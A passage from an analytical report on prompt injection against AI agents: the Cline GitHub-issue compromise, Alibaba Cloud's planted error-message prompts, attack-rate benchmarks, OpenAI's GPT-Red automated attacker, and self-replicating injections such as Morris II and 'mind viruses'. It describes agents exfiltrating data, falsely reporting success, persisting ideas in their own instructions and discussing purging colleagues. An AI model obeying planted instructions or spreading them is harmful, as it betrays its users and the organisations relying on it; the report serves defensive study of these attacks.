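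Proofpoint examined samples of what the tools produce, so the tools exist. It does not say how many buyers there are or give an example of an agent obeying one of the samples, and it considers it debatable whether an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDF files as intended. Underhill (2026) also notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect demand. A working market would matter more than any single tool because buyers would not need to understand how assistants retrieve and process mail.

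Proofpoint cites one real attempt, which Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 had found earlier in the year. A scam page contained instructions meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve it. The fraudsters were still targeting people, and needed to mislead the AI only to get past its review.

### An unauthorized software release

The clearest confirmed effect was on Cline, an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to read and sort the problem reports that anyone can file on the project's public GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that Claude could also run commands, so a stranger's report could get the model to run a program. An attacker could then use another weakness, in the automated build system, to reach the credentials Cline used to publish new versions.

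The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this and reported it privately on 1 January 2026, but got no answer, even after several reminders. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its credentials, including an exposed access token (a digital key that lets its holder in without a password) for npm, the service many developers use to install software. But it deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one stayed valid. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

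Khan's publication does not seem to have caused the attack, because someone had used his method before it came out. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. An unknown person had filed it on 28 January with a planted instruction copied from Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests on a publicly visible copy of the project, and he says he did not test on Cline's own repository, according to a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. His private report was 27 days old when the attacker filed the issue, so Cline could have prevented the theft by answering the report promptly. Cline could also have prevented the release, though not the theft, by deleting the right token.

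Neither Cline nor Bargury has published a log showing Claude following the planted instruction. The evidence linking the issue to the release is therefore circumstantial, though strong. It consists of the recovered text, the known flaw and the use of a token that the flaw had exposed. The Hacker News (2026) treats the link as established.

Nobody has published a confirmed number of installations of the altered version. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which takes its title from another company's blog, counts these as 4,000 affected computers, but a download count also includes repeated downloads and downloads by build servers and security scanners. Microsoft observed only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News.

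The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the altered version installed it without starting its background service. Cline found no other changes and no theft of user data. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably looking for flaws to report and wanted to demonstrate this one. Someone else with the same token could have sent malicious code to the same users.

This was a zero-click attack in the strict sense, because the stranger's issue started the agent without any employee prompting it. Cline compares giving a model command access in such a setting to giving every GitHub user that access. It has removed the automated sorting and says any future version will be read-only, which is a sounder fix than training the model to recognize planted issues.

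### A larger theft without a misled model

The theft of data through Salesloft Drift in August 2025 is easy to confuse with a prompt injection attack, but it was much larger than any known attack of that kind. Drift is an AI chat tool for sales teams that companies connect to Salesforce and other systems. Between 8 and 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to enter its customers' Salesforce databases. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's threat intelligence group knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025), the attackers exported large amounts of data and looked especially for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud.

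Anyone with a valid token could make the same requests as Drift, so the attackers did not have to mislead the chat tool's model or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Better training against planted instructions, a filter or a CaMeL-style fixed plan would therefore have made no difference. Customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and replacing its tokens often.

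In this theft, as when a message misleads an agent, the damage depended on the permissions a company had delegated. Drift held access tokens for hundreds of companies' systems, including systems other than Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* on 26 August. Two days later they widened the warning and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A company that worries only about misleading emails may overlook the risk from the suppliers of its connectors.

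### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

In December 2026, planted instructions reached an AI agent through a source most companies would have trusted, Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. A developer in China was using the tool through the agent when ordinary requests began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of the error messages contained instructions for the agent to provide the computer's login name and public internet address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own model, task, instructions and tools. The requests didn't require any of this information.

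The developer checked that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers. On 2 December the company confirmed that it had sent them and described them as a security measure. It said frequent requests from an agent had triggered a rule against automated abuse, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company said it would use the answers only for security. It promised to take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

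This explanation does not account for the developer also being able to trigger the prompt with a single request that carried the tool's identifier. The Hacker News suggests that an earlier hour of heavy use might have marked his set-up, but the evidence is inconclusive. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer did not supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

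This is a rare case in which the party responsible has admitted the attempt. The motive resembles that of the many site owners in Khodayari and colleagues' study who plant text to expose or deter automated visitors. But a cloud customer's agent may have access to billing, databases and identity records, unlike a program that only collects web pages. The company had good reasons to suspect abuse, but they did not entitle it to collect its customers' instructions in this way, and it was right to promise to stop.

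It is also a difficult case for defences that sort sources into trusted and untrusted. A company applying Meta's Rule of Two, or the labels in FIDES, might well have put its own cloud provider on the trusted list. A safer rule is to accept the provider's answer as data about the customer's servers, without letting any text in it determine what the agent does next.

### Why are there so few known victims?

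Sceptics have a strong case that zero-click attacks on office assistants have so far been mainly a research subject. The security companies behind EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and similar findings reported no thefts by criminals. Almost nobody plants text on the public web to steal data. Proofpoint, which sells email security and would profit from more alarm, acknowledges that the vast majority of reporting comes from research and speculation. It attributes this to criminals having little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. The Drift attack also supports the sceptics, since the attackers got the data of hundreds of companies without needing to mislead a model.

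A successful attack of this kind leaves the victim little to notice, as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak showed. Even the Cline intrusion seems to have gone unnoticed for almost three weeks. It was discovered only after the intruder published an altered program, which StepSecurity's monitoring detected 14 minutes later. A thief who used an assistant to copy a price list would have no reason to publish anything, so the theft might not be discovered this way.

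This reply could explain why a few thefts stayed hidden, but it becomes less convincing as the supposed number grows. If, for illustration, each theft had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be known is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, for 20 thefts and 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, for 100. The lack of known cases is therefore compatible with a modest number of hidden thefts, but hard to reconcile with hundreds unless the chance of discovery is far below 5%. It may be that low for thefts by spies, who want them to stay secret. Criminals who demand a ransom have to tell the victim what they took, although the victim may never learn that they got in through an assistant.

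On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right that criminals had not used these attacks widely by the end of 2026. But researchers have repeatedly made the attacks work on products that companies use, and criminal use could grow quickly if the tools Proofpoint found turn out to be effective.

The suppliers hold most of the evidence that could settle the argument. Microsoft gave an assurance about EchoLeak without explaining it. Such assurances would be more useful if suppliers stated which records they searched, how far back those records went, whether they covered the whole time the flaw was open, and how many suspicious cases they found. An outside auditor could check these details without publishing any customer's data.

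Mail providers could supply figures that studies of the public web can't. They could count how many messages per million contain instructions addressed to an AI, how many of those an assistant retrieved, and how many led to a tool call or outgoing request that the user had not asked for. Many such messages but almost no unrequested actions would mean that attempts are common and the defences are working.

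Underhill advises companies that use agents to log the sources an agent reads and the tool calls it makes. The log has to link the two, so that an investigator who finds an odd request can see which email was in the agent's context at the time. Without that link, a theft through an assistant may look like an employee's ordinary work, and investigators may blame a stolen password. Incident databases could help by recording separately whether someone found planted text, whether an agent followed it and what the victim lost.

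If suppliers searched a full year of complete records and found many attempts but no thefts, the sceptics' explanation would be hard to dispute. Finding even a few dozen thefts that no customer had noticed would mean companies could no longer treat the lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

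## How often newer models are still misled, 2026

Until suppliers publish what their own records show, tests are the best evidence of how often agents obey planted instructions, but their results vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that 0.05% of the attacks in one test succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's 2026 models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built on office tasks, reports a rate of 33.3% for the same model. Both figures can be right because the tests used different attacks and situations.

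### What a test measures

A tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarizing the week's customer complaints from a mailbox. The tester also plants an instruction in one of the emails, for example to send the customer list to an outside address, and runs the agent with simulated tools. A program then searches the log of tool calls for a message to that address. The log is more reliable than the agent's answer because a misled agent may report that all went well, as Comet did after taking over its user's 1Password account.

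The tester also has to score the summary, because an agent that does nothing will pass any safety test. Reco, a security company, gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what it had found and why it was refusing. Reco was testing the models with attacks, so Fable 5 may return fewer empty responses in ordinary work. Still, if an assistant returns nothing whenever a customer's email looks odd, an outsider could stop work by sending odd emails.

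The published rate also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios, where a scenario is one combination of task, tools and attacker's goal. If a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each of five, the attack success rate is 0.5% of attempts but 50% of scenarios. The first figure estimates the chance that a single message works, and the second is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying can achieve.

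How often attacks succeed also depends on where the agent works. Anthropic gave separate rates for different settings in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports its tests of the model. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, with the safeguards protecting three of them.

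### Old attacks and new ones

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks written in advance, so they are easy to repeat and every model faces the same attacks. But developers can train their models on those attacks or similar ones. Real attackers also revise attacks that fail, which these tests don't account for. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, scoring so close to perfect that the tests could no longer detect improvement.

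In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested email agents against an attacker who knew only the victim's email address and needed the agent to process one message. Standard attacks from earlier research, which openly tell the agent to do something else, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. Attacks that the researchers designed for email agents succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%). Testing with only the standard attacks would have greatly understated how often these agents can be misled.

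The researchers then tested 63 email applications in use, with six language models and ten email services, and misled every application at least once. The first success took an average of 1.84 to 1.89 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be about 53% or 54%, somewhat lower than in the controlled trials but still far too high for an agent that can send and delete mail. The harmful outcomes they studied ranged from theft of private mail to false answers, so not every success was a leak.

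Wu and colleagues reported their findings to 67 suppliers, of which 22 acknowledged the risk, and the work led to 16 CVE numbers. Most of the general-purpose defences they tried did not help. Defences that check whether an action fits the user's task lowered the attack's success rate. Adding a step to verify the email's claims with the mail service before the agent acted on them blocked the attack, but an attacker could switch to claims the mail service cannot confirm. The study dates from 2025, so its figures do not apply to models released in 2026. Its comparison of old and new attacks is still a reason to distrust any low score from a fixed test.

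If the attack adapts to each model, two models may face different attacks, which makes their results harder to compare. If a tester changes the model, the attack and the tools together, nobody can tell which change led to a lower rate of successful attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method that combines adaptive attacks with changing one variable at a time. A buyer could do the same by keeping the agent's tools and permissions fixed and changing only the model.

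### Models trained to attack

People can write adaptive attacks, but doing so is slow and expensive, so OpenAI has trained language models to write them. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that targeted the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker proposed an instruction to plant, a simulator ran the browser agent on it, and the attacker received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It could then revise the instruction and repeat the process several times before choosing a final version.

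OpenAI's own attacker had an advantage over outsiders' attackers because it could use the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI does not share. OpenAI reported that its attacker could lead the browser agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. The company used these attacks to train a new version of the browser agent to resist them, a method known as adversarial training, and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders could not judge how much it had helped.

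GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, trains alongside the models it attacks. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defending models earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. As they improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop earning rewards and it has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training.

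To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated indirect-injection scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues had published in 2025 and that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. These percentages count scenarios, not individual messages. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it tried more often. A large advantage is still plausible, and it suggests that a low rate of successful attacks by human testers is weak evidence that a model is safe.

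GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulated copy whose tool calls it could observe. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The practice on a copy is worrying because an attacker who rehearses elsewhere may need only one message to the real target, whose owner would then have no earlier failures to notice.

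OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported large gains. On the company's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. That ratio doesn't show how often either model failed, since it would fit a fall from 60% to 10% as well as one from 0.6% to 0.1%. GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. Both figures are for direct injection, so neither is a good guide to what happens when an assistant reads a stranger's email. For indirect injection, OpenAI reported scores above 97% on several tests with developer tools and web browsing.

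The 0.05% also calls for caution because GPT-5.6 was tested against GPT-Red, the same attacker whose attacks it had trained on. OpenAI used scenarios it had kept out of the training, so the model could not simply have memorized the right answers, but it may have become familiar with GPT-Red's style. Ye and colleagues' findings would predict this problem if resistance depends on resemblance to known attacks. OpenAI's experience also suggests it, since training the attacker for longer uncovered new threats that worked on existing models.

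The training does not seem to have made the model less useful. OpenAI tested for general ability and unnecessary refusals, and found normal abilities unaffected. That is an advantage over designs such as FIDES, which limit the damage by blocking some legitimate work.

### What the developers report

On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its system card for the models that serve ChatGPT's paying and free users. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. These scores mean it failed 2.87% of the time on indirect injection and 0.01% on direct attempts. The tests may not have been equally hard, but the model did worse on indirect injection, the kind of attack that reaches an assistant through email.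 Cross adds that OpenAI's testers identified self-replicating injections, which get an agent to copy the planted instruction into its own output.

The Decoder and the consultancy Digital Applied have reported several figures from the system cards for Anthropic's models. These appear below with OpenAI's figures. All are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
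|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | Successful attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Attacks on a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by the security company Gray Swan | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-Red's direct injections | Individual attempts | 0.05% |
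| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 100% minus the published score | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 100% minus the published score | 4.20% |

Only the last two rows come from the same test, so readers cannot use the table to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. Changes in testing also make one company's models hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 coding attacks in February, while Digital Applied (2026) gives attack success rates of 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. The increase after Opus 4.6 could equally mean that Opus 4.8 was easier to mislead or that Anthropic used stronger attacks. The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is better evidence of progress because Digital Applied compares the two models on one measure. If the 0.41% refers to individual attempts, though, 200 attempts would still produce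 an average of 0.82 successes per scenario.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on a result of zero failures in 129 scenarios. That is an excellent score, but a sample of that size can't establish a rate of zero. If the true failure rate for such scenarios were 2.3%, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of finding no failures in 129. The article also reports that the rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, so Anthropic's card contains evidence that the wider problem remains.

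Anthropic had already claimed the best result so far on a Gray Swan test in June, for Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5. When it presented Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". That model had also done better than its rivals, but persistent attackers could still mislead it.

OpenAI's October card also warns that more intelligent models increasingly recognize when they are in a test, and that they sometimes mistake an obstacle in it for a prompt injection, 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The warning concerns OpenAI's tests of whether models respect restrictions and warnings, but it applies here too, because a model that resists a planted instruction when the mailbox looks artificial may be less careful in a real mailbox.

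### Office tasks with current models

FrontierBreach is PromptArmor's outside test of several current models. PromptArmor added attacks to GDPval, an existing set of realistic office tasks, basing them on attacks its researchers had found in real products. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy, which takes many steps. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and changing systems without permission. All models ran at medium reasoning effort. The table gives some of the results, with PromptArmor's 95% margins of error.

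| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
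| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The differences between the top models are less certain than their ranking suggests. Every rate in the ranking is a multiple of 1/210, which suggests 210 runs per model, and PromptArmor's note "k=5" probably means five runs of each of 42 scenarios. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would then be five successful attacks, which could all have come from a single scenario. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also overlap too much for the test to show which is safer. If the five runs of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the true margins are wider than the published ones.

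Larger differences are harder to dismiss. The rate for xAI's models fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, and GPT-6 Astra was misled less than a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models are not always safer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 31.4%, while the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had a rate of 50.0%. A company that lets its supplier replace the model behind an assistant should therefore repeat its own tests after each change. It should also check which model it is using, because the average across the 21 models in the original ranking was 34.9%, far above the best results.

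The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0% in Anthropic's browser test and 10.0% in the office tasks of PromptArmor's FrontierBreach. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates against leading models. A test designed to get high rates will contain attacks that its makers expect to work, so 10% is not the chance that an ordinary fraudster's first email succeeds. Model developers, on the other hand, benefit from low rates, which help sell their models, and they choose which tests go into a system card. The office tasks are the closer match for a company that plans to connect an assistant to its files and mail, though a supplier's filters and confirmation requests might lower the rate in a finished product.

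### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose that one planted instruction in 1,000 succeeds, which would be better than most of the rates above. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

An attacker would need about 693 attempts for an even chance of success. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the number falls to 24. Both figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the number needed could be higher or lower.

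Sending the same message again may add little, because an instruction that failed against a model once will often fail again for the same reason. Some tasks or products may also be much harder to attack than others. Imagine ten companies, where an attack never works on the agents at nine of them but works 1% of the time on the agent at the tenth. The average success rate is again 0.1%. But 1,000 attempts against one of these companies, chosen at random, would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because the attack can work only at the tenth company, where success is almost certain.

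The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in Gray Swan's test, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Ten attempts raised the rate to 33.6%, and 100 raised it to 63%. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% and 99%. The actual rates were lower because the easy cases gave way first, leaving much harder ones. Of the cases that held out for ten attempts, 44% gave way during the next 90, or about 0.65% per attempt.

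An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, because each attempt can be more effective than the last. Wu and colleagues raised the success rate at least ninefold by changing their method, which was more efficient than repeating the old attacks. A supplier that notices a series of failed attacks can also learn from them by blocking the sender, adding the attacks to its training and warning other customers.

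The best argument for the developers' view that falling rates make the risk manageable is that attackers need more attempts. When the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker has to send about ten times as many messages for the same chance of success, and someone could notice any of them. OpenAI describes its aim as making attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", which doesn't require a rate of zero. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate "drops to ~0" when Opus 5's training is combined with probes that look for prompt injection and with the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This supports using several safeguards at once, at least for coding. But "~0" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, and that difference matters a great deal to a company that receives thousands of outside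 messages a day.

Critics reply that an attacker needs only one success. Email costs almost nothing to send, so sending ten times as many messages may add little to the attacker's costs. The company may also not notice failed attempts if they take place elsewhere. GPT-Red practised on a copy of the vending-machine agent, and anyone who can buy access to the same model and connectors as a company can do something similar. The company might then receive a single message that has already worked many times elsewhere. If thousands of companies use the same assistant, that message may work on many of them.

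The critics are right about agents for which one successful attack would be a disaster, but their argument doesn't hold for every agent, since companies accept many small risks that sometimes go wrong. With 1,000 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.1%, a company should expect about one successful attack a year. That is tolerable if the worst the agent can do is book a false appointment or grant a £50 refund, and a better model makes it more so. But even one successful attack in ten years is unacceptable if the agent can send out the whole customer database.

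Before giving an agent more permissions because of a better score, a company should ask its supplier how often attacks succeed within one, ten and 100 attempts. Those figures should come from tests in which outsiders can revise their attacks and the agent uses the connectors the company plans to switch on. The company should also ask how many legitimate tasks the agent finished in the same test. A single percentage from a fixed set of attacks is not enough evidence to justify the extra access.

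## Messages that get agents to copy them, 2024 to 2026

An attack success rate measures the effect of one message on one agent. A self-replicating injection also gets the agent to copy the injection into something it sends, so the injection can reach agents whose owners the attacker has never contacted. A company could then receive it from a longtime customer, in a reply that the customer's assistant wrote.

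In the ServiceNow case, the effect ended when the second agent finished its task. A self-replicating injection can keep spreading after an agent finishes its task, because each agent that follows it produces a new copy for other agents to read.

### Morris II

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a fuller test of an idea that Greshake and colleagues had tried on a mock assistant. They called their attack Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

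The test assistants stored incoming emails and retrieved relevant ones when drafting new messages. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the planted text had to take priority over the model's other instructions, make the model repeat it in its output, and cause some harm. The spread depended largely on storage, because the email stayed in the assistant's records and the assistant could retrieve it whenever it drafted a message on a related subject. The new draft then carried the planted text to someone else.

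The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a US energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed. The assistants repeated the planted text and added private details from the victim's mail to the emails they wrote. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers showed in a controlled set-up that this kind of spread is feasible, but nobody observed such a worm on public email systems. The spread also required the assistant to store, retrieve and process the outsider's message automatically.

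Cohen, Bitton and Nassi proposed a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares what an assistant writes with what it has read and looks for suspicious repetition. Repetition is a sensible sign to look for because every self-replicating injection has to be copied. But people routinely quote and forward each other's emails, so repetition alone doesn't prove an attack.

Such a detector would also miss an attack that spreads without the agent copying anything. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists ZombieAgent, the attack on ChatGPT's connectors, as self-replicating, along with Morris II and demonstrations on cooperating agents and coding assistants. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* more cautiously calls it "worm-like". According to Radware, ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server,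 which then emailed the planted instruction to each address. ChatGPT never reproduced the instruction, so its output contained no copy to detect. Unlike a true self-replicating injection, this version needs the attacker's server to keep spreading, so blocking that server would stop it.

### Ideas that agents pass on

In Morris II, the assistant kept retrieving the message from its storage. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied whether one agent could also persuade others to spread a text. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. They had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many rounds and kept those that spread best. They used Kimi K2.5, an open model, because Claude models refused to write such texts.

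In their first experiment, the researchers had six agents work on a shared coding project. They put the text into one agent's standing instructions and allowed it only to message the others. They counted another agent as infected only if its notes at the end clearly advocated the idea. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 took up the idea that AI should dominate humans. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Harmless ideas spread much more widely. One group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents switched from its coding task to a project for translating whale calls.

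Infected agents often took actions as well as talking. Some wrote files meant to preserve the idea after a restart, and some discussed "purging" colleagues who had not adopted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, who had to persuade the rest, the idea usually didn't spread past that colleague.

The second experiment therefore tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages, and the software then erased their conversation but kept their files. In one of these files, each agent kept a description of itself and its goals. The software loaded this file into the agent's standing instructions at every restart, so anything the agent had written there then carried high authority. An infected agent then met a new one, and the process repeated for up to ten handovers.

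Many ideas changed as agents passed them on. A text about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on ordinary server software, which kept spreading without the original idea. Texts that got agents to copy them word for word lasted better, and repeated rewriting tended to produce them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried texts meant to make agents take an action. Four of these spread through both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: one advertised a cryptocurrency, one secretly marked code files, one deleted a user's files and one ran an unknown installer. A fifth, meant to steal secrets, had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 despite repeated attempts to improve it. That failure is mildly reassuring because data theft is the main danger for office assistants.

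Infected agents spread the text much more often when they saved it in the file that became part of their instructions. The 88% that did so infected the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never passed it on. A company can act on this finding by denying agents permission to edit their own standing instructions, which doesn't require improving the model.

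A one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas worked even better. It made agents almost completely immune, even to new texts that the researchers evolved to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its own file.

This is a much better result than Microsoft's researchers got in 2024, when a warning alone barely reduced attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer models may follow warnings better. It probably also helps that few honest messages ask an agent to copy them into its instructions and pass them on, so a model has something specific to refuse. But the attacking texts all came from one fairly simple method, which the researchers describe only as sufficient for their experiments. A determined attacker might find a text that gets past the warning.

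The choice of model also mattered, but larger models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the text from its own file and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do, as office assistants usually have, spread the text less, mostly because they continued with the work and did not return to the text.

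Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present risk real but limited, mainly because making an effective message takes considerable effort, the message may not work on other models, and simple countermeasures stop it. Developers' work against other ways of misleading models should also help. Attackers also seldom need a message to spread this way. Misleading one agent in a team may already give access to the computer all the agents share, and on a social network it may be easier to post the same message thousands of times.

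The last argument is weaker for large companies. An attacker may be able to write only to an agent that answers customers, while the valuable permissions belong to an agent several steps away. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect self-spreading text to become more attractive as companies use more specialized agents. They also warn that it could be hard to remove once widespread, because any agent still infected could reinfect the others.

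The experiments probably make spread look easier than it would be in an office. The researchers infected the first agent directly, so they did not test whether an outsider's email could infect it. The agents could usually talk for ten turns or more, and most had few other tasks.

### OpenAI's finding

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, one of nine reports on a new website about failures of its models. OpenAI had found such injections in June, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red.

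According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given the attacking models, on top of the usual goals, the goal of getting the target model to repeat the planted instruction somewhere others could read it. Most of the simulated tasks involved connectors such as email and calendars. The attacking models therefore made worms because OpenAI had asked for copying, not on their own initiative. The result shows that an automated attacker can find ways to get an instruction copied when given that goal.

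OpenAI described three examples:

| Task | What the misled agent did | Attacking model | Misled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an email and arrange a training session | Replied in Spanish and included the whole planted email | GPT-5.4-mini, trained in the style of GPT-Red | GPT-5.4-mini |
| Make a spreadsheet from a set of data | Deleted the report and copied the attack into a file | GPT-5.4-mini, trained in the style of GPT-Red | GPT-5.4-mini |
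| A task involving Slack messages | Followed a trail of messages away from the user's request, then sent a message and forwarded the attack | GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex software | GPT-5.5 |

The email example is the simplest and shows why ordinary-looking text can be enough. The reply was in the wrong language but otherwise did the job, and many replies include the message they answer. The Slack example is more worrying because the agent took several steps to get from the user's task to the attacker's. 凤凰网's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared in weaker models. That is true of GPT-5.4-mini but misleading about GPT-5.5, which Peters-Gill and colleagues counted among the strongest models in their tests of CaMeL.

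In each example, one agent reproduces the text. None shows a second agent reading the copy and copying it again, so OpenAI demonstrated only a single step of a worm's spread. That doesn't show the text would keep spreading, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a text can succeed once and fail at the next step. In the email example, the copy also went back to the sender, so it could reach new people only if the reply had other recipients or somebody forwarded it.

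Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls. OpenAI said it published the finding because the attack type was new, not because of an incident. The attack type was not entirely new, since Morris II was already two years old, but the finding extends the evidence to much more recent models and a wider range of office tasks.

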